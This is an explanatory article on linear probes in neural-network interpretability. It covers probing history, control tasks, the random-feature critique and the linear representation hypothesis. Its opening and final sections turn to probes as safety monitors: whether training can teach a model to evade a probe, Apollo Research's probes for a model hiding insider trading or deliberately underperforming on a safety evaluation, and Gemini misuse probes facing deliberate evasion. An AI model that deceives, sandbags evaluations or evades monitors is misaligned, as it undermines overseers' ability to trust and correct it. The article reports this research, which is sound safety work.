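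The probes also kept working on the trained model. When Prasad and colleagues used them to choose the best of 32 corrections, the success rate was almost the same whether the activations came from the trained model or the frozen copy. They conclude that, in this case, it was easier for the model to learn the intended behaviour than to evade the probe. They tested this on a single training run of only 360 steps, and they acknowledge that more optimisation could change the result.

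Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,818 over the first 300 steps, while Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,064, about 90 times as much. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire nevertheless agreed that the company's techniques for guiding training with interpretability are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

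## How later interpretability research adapted the probe

The networks in the previous sections were trained to predict the same classes as the probes. Alain and Bengio note that researchers can instead fit probes to any set of labels, to test whether a given layer contains information about a chosen factor. They don't name a specific factor, and they report no experiment of this kind.

Most later probing research tests for properties that the network was not trained to predict, which makes a good score harder to explain. A probe can recognise ImageNet classes from the last block of ResNet-50 because training pushed the network to separate those classes. But image classifiers aren't trained to report how much of a picture is green. If a probe can predict this from a layer, the network may have computed it because it helps with classification. The information may also have survived from the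 pixels without serving any purpose, or the probe may have computed it from other features.

Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, trained Inception v3 to recognise 47 kinds of texture, then trained it again with random labels, which it could only memorise. Linear probes for the amount of green, blue or yellow in an image did about as well on both networks, while probes for orange and red did markedly worse on the network trained with random labels. The researchers conclude that simple concepts help a network memorise. They may be right, but a network that retained colour information without using it could produce the same probe results.

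### Concepts in images and chess

In *Network Dissection* (2017), an early paper to cite the probe, Bau, Zhou and colleagues mention linear probes as related work but train none. They compared single units of image networks with 1,197 labelled visual concepts, such as lamps, wheels and stripes. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and measured how well these overlapped with the regions people had labelled.

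A linear probe can find information in a layer, but its score doesn't depend on whether one unit carries that information or hundreds share it. *Network Dissection* (Bau et al., 2017) applied a random rotation to the 256 units of a layer in AlexNet, which replaced each unit with a mixture of all of them. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. A linear probe would score the same before and after, because its weights can be rotated to match.

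Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues used linear classifiers more directly in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To study the concept "striped", they collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, ran both through the network, and trained a linear classifier to tell their activations apart at one layer. The concept activation vector is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary that points towards the striped examples.

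They then use this vector to test whether stripes matter to the network's decisions. If h is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the layer's activations, and v is the concept vector, the sensitivity for one image is

S = ∇h · v.

A positive S means that a small step in the "striped" direction raises the zebra score. The final measure is the share of zebra images for which S is positive. Since even random pictures produce a vector, Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random examples and discard concepts whose results don't differ consistently from 0.5. The method confirmed, for instance, that red matters for fire engines and stripes for zebras, although neither concept was among the networks' class labels.

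McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, kept the idea of measuring every layer throughout training. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or concepts. The researchers trained linear probes on the output of each of its 20 blocks, at many points in training, for concepts such as mobility, king safety and having a bishop pair (one bishop on light squares and one on dark). Most of the concepts came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program, or from code the researchers wrote. Their "what-when-where plots" show what concept a probe can read, when in training, and where in the network.

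"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" compared each probe with one trained on the raw board position and one trained to predict random numbers. The first comparison is necessary because some concepts can be read from the board without any network. For example, a player with two bishops almost always has one on each colour, so a weighted sum that counts bishops is nearly enough to detect the bishop pair. For many concepts, however, probes on AlphaZero's layers did better than probes on the board. Many concepts became readable at about the same point early in training, when the program's choice of moves also changed rapidly. A second training run gave very similar results.

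### A parallel tradition in language research

Probing in language research has other origins besides the 2016 paper. In addition to the early sentence probes mentioned in the first section, Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) includes work on "diagnostic classifiers", another name for much the same method. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) lists Alain and Bengio with two other papers from 2016 as early users of linear probes. Language researchers probed for properties other than the training target from the start, and they also developed some of the main objections to probing.

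### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe has trainable weights, so it may score well by learning the task itself from activations that only identify the input. Hewitt and Liang measured this with ELMo, a language model that represents each word in its context. Their probes labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

For comparison, they made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps in every sentence. "Cat" might always be label 17. Since these labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define

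selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the random one. This supports Alain and Bengio's preference for linear probes, though even a linear probe memorised a good deal. Dropout, the usual way to regularise larger probes, didn't reliably help.

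Judging layers by selectivity can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The word itself is probably easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with both the real task and the control task. Comparing layers by accuracy alone, as the 2016 paper did, can therefore confuse how well a layer represents a property with how easily a probe can memorise labels from it.

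Other researchers objected to the design of the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same label in the control task. The control rewards pure memorisation, so it doesn't resemble the task it is supposed to check. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which accounts for the effort needed to reach a given accuracy. It reports that this measure, unlike selectivity, doesn't require careful tuning of the probe.

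Researchers still use control tasks, which they choose to test for the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a language model's written reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance.

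A probe can have high selectivity without having found the property it was trained to detect, so the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode that property. For example, if most of the deceptive examples in a dataset are longer than the honest ones, a probe that detects length will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. This gives it high selectivity even though it hasn't found deception.

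### Readable but unused

Even when a probe finds a property that the activations really encode, this doesn't show that the network uses the property. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation. To test whether the network uses a property, researchers usually alter the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel, Jacovi and Goldberg removed the linearly readable information about a property from a language model's activations, then measured how much its word predictions changed. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much the model depended on that property. Kim and colleagues' sensitivity measure uses the same idea, but it estimates the effect of a very small change to the activations without making one.

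A model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without ever seeing a board, passed both kinds of test. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg raised accuracy to 99% by changing the labels to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, which suggests that the model did represent the board linearly. When they shifted the activations along the directions the probes had found, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

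The Othello case also shows that a linear probe can score poorly even when the model has the information. The researchers' first labels, black and white, didn't match how the model organised that information. A piece's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the player about to move and which colour that player is. This combination is much like XOR, which a linear probe can't compute from the two parts.

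### Why random features can pass

Many studies still rely mainly on a probe's high accuracy on held-out data as evidence that a model represents a property. In *Addition in Four Movements*, for example, Yan (2025) takes accuracy at or near 100% to mean that a language model has formed a clear and stable representation of the property. Probes trained to predict whether a digit is carried in three-digit addition reached that level by layer 19 of a 32-layer model.

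Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that this test is too easy to pass. With enough random features, a linear probe can predict almost any smooth function of the input, even if the network has learned nothing, because such a function can be written as an average over infinitely many random features, each with a suitable weight. A probe can approximate that average with a sample of d features, and the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. The untrained MNIST network described earlier, where random layers lowered the probes' error, is a small example of this effect.

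A successful probe therefore fits two very different situations. The factor may account for most of the variation in the layer, or it may be one of countless things that a linear rule can extract from a rich mixture. Kutluozen and colleagues call the first case a linear world model and propose three tests to tell them apart:

- **Reverse predictivity** turns the probe around and measures how much of the variation in the activations the factors can predict.
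- **Spectral concentration** measures whether the factors linearly explain the layer's main directions of variation.
- **Out-of-distribution generalisation** measures whether a probe still works on data unlike its training data.

Suppose a layer has 100 activations with equal variance. Two of them are the coordinates of an object, and the other 98 are uncorrelated with its position. A probe can recover the position perfectly, but the position accounts for only 2% of the layer's variance.

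In a simulation, they fed two hidden coordinates through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small network with 1,024 units per layer. They compared an untrained network with two trained to output the coordinates, one of which was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. R² is the share of variation that a prediction accounts for, so a perfect prediction scores 1.

| Network | Ordinary probe R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | R² outside the training range |
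|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Trained without it | 1.000 | 0.786 | close to 1 | 0.996 |
| Untrained | 1.000 | about 0.2 | 0.713 | 0.892 |

The ordinary probe could not distinguish the three networks. Reverse predictivity separated them clearly. The other two tests separated the untrained network less well at this width than at smaller widths.

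The researchers then tested six vision transformers on drawings of four people and two animals, using probes that predicted the 12 coordinates of their positions. They drew every scene in both an underwater style and a Western style, so they could train a probe on one and test it on the other. Each cell below gives the result for the pretrained network, then for the same architecture with random weights.

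| Network | Ordinary probe R² | Reverse R² | Correlation in the other style |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3-B | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3-L | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT-B | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP-B | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

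Pretraining raised reverse R² to roughly seven to eleven times its value with random weights, but it remained far below 1. Twelve factors can't explain all the variation in a layer that varies in more than twelve directions, so the researchers also calculated the highest value possible for each network. The six networks reached only 26% to 38% of that maximum.

Some of the comparisons in the appendices raise even more doubt about ordinary probing. A linear probe on the drawings themselves, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, predicted the positions with an R² of 0.995, higher than probes achieved on any of the transformers. On ResNet-50, where Alain and Bengio had found steadily falling probe errors, the probe did slightly better with random weights (0.95) than after training (0.93). A researcher who reported only the trained network's score would have had no reason to suspect that an untrained one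 could do as well.

The new tests have problems too. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, DINOv3-B had a reverse R² of 0.09 after pretraining but 0.61 with random weights. In such plain images, position and size account for much of the variation in the pixels, so a network that hardly changes its input can score well. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore say that a low score can rule out a linear world model, but a high score can't establish one.

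Their definition is also much stricter than what most people mean when they say that a network represents something linearly. A general-purpose vision network represents far more than 12 coordinates, so there's no reason to expect those coordinates to dominate a layer. Even if the reverse R² is low, the network could still store each coordinate along its own direction and use it. The test on a new style matters more to someone who wants to rely on a probe, and in that test the correlations fell to between 0.26 and 0.48.

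### A hypothesis the paper did not state

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in the space of their activations. Some papers credit it to Alain and Bengio. For example, *BlueGlass* (Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl, 2025) cites them for the claims that representations correspond to directions and that they become more linearly separable with depth. Only the claim about depth comes from the 2016 paper, where it appears in the final version.

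Lee and colleagues trace the term's popularity in machine learning to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022). They count two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They also distinguish a strong version, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, which requires this of only some features.

How well a linear probe separates classes is easy to confuse with what its directions mean, because every linear probe has a weight vector for each class, and each vector has a direction. Kim and colleagues already credited Alain and Bengio with showing that simple linear classifiers can learn "meaningful directions", although the 2016 paper measured how well its probes classified and didn't study what their directions meant.

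A linear probe can classify a feature perfectly even when the model doesn't represent it along a single direction. Researchers have found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis. A linear classifier can separate seven evenly spaced points on a circle without error by giving each day a weight vector that points toward it. But no single direction runs through the days in order from Monday to Sunday, because Sunday is next to Monday on the circle.

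### Detecting deception and misuse

AI safety researchers want to use probes as monitors that detect when a model is deceiving someone or helping with an attack. It matters less here whether the model uses the property that the probe detects, because a monitor only has to classify inputs correctly. However, those include inputs that nobody anticipated when training it.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether linear probes could detect deception by Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. They trained the probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers, then tested them in more realistic situations, such as the model hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. The probes separated deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC between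 0.96 and 0.999, where 1 is perfect. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in the tests.

The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence. One difficulty is the number of false alarms. If 100 of a million responses were deceptive, such a probe would catch at least 95 but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

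Detectors can also fail when the data changes only slightly. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann tested earlier methods for reading from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Classifiers trained on ordinary statements generalised poorly to negated statements of the same kind. They had evidently learned something that correlated with truth in the training examples but not elsewhere.

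Google DeepMind met a similar problem when developing probes to detect attempts to misuse Gemini for cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) reports that existing probe designs failed when inputs were much longer than those in the training data. New designs helped with length, but probes also needed varied training data to handle long conversations and deliberate evasion. The researchers also found that combining probes with a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best accuracy with little computation, since a probe reuses activations Gemini has already computed and can leave doubtful cases to the slower classifier. Google has since deployed such probes in public versions of Gemini.
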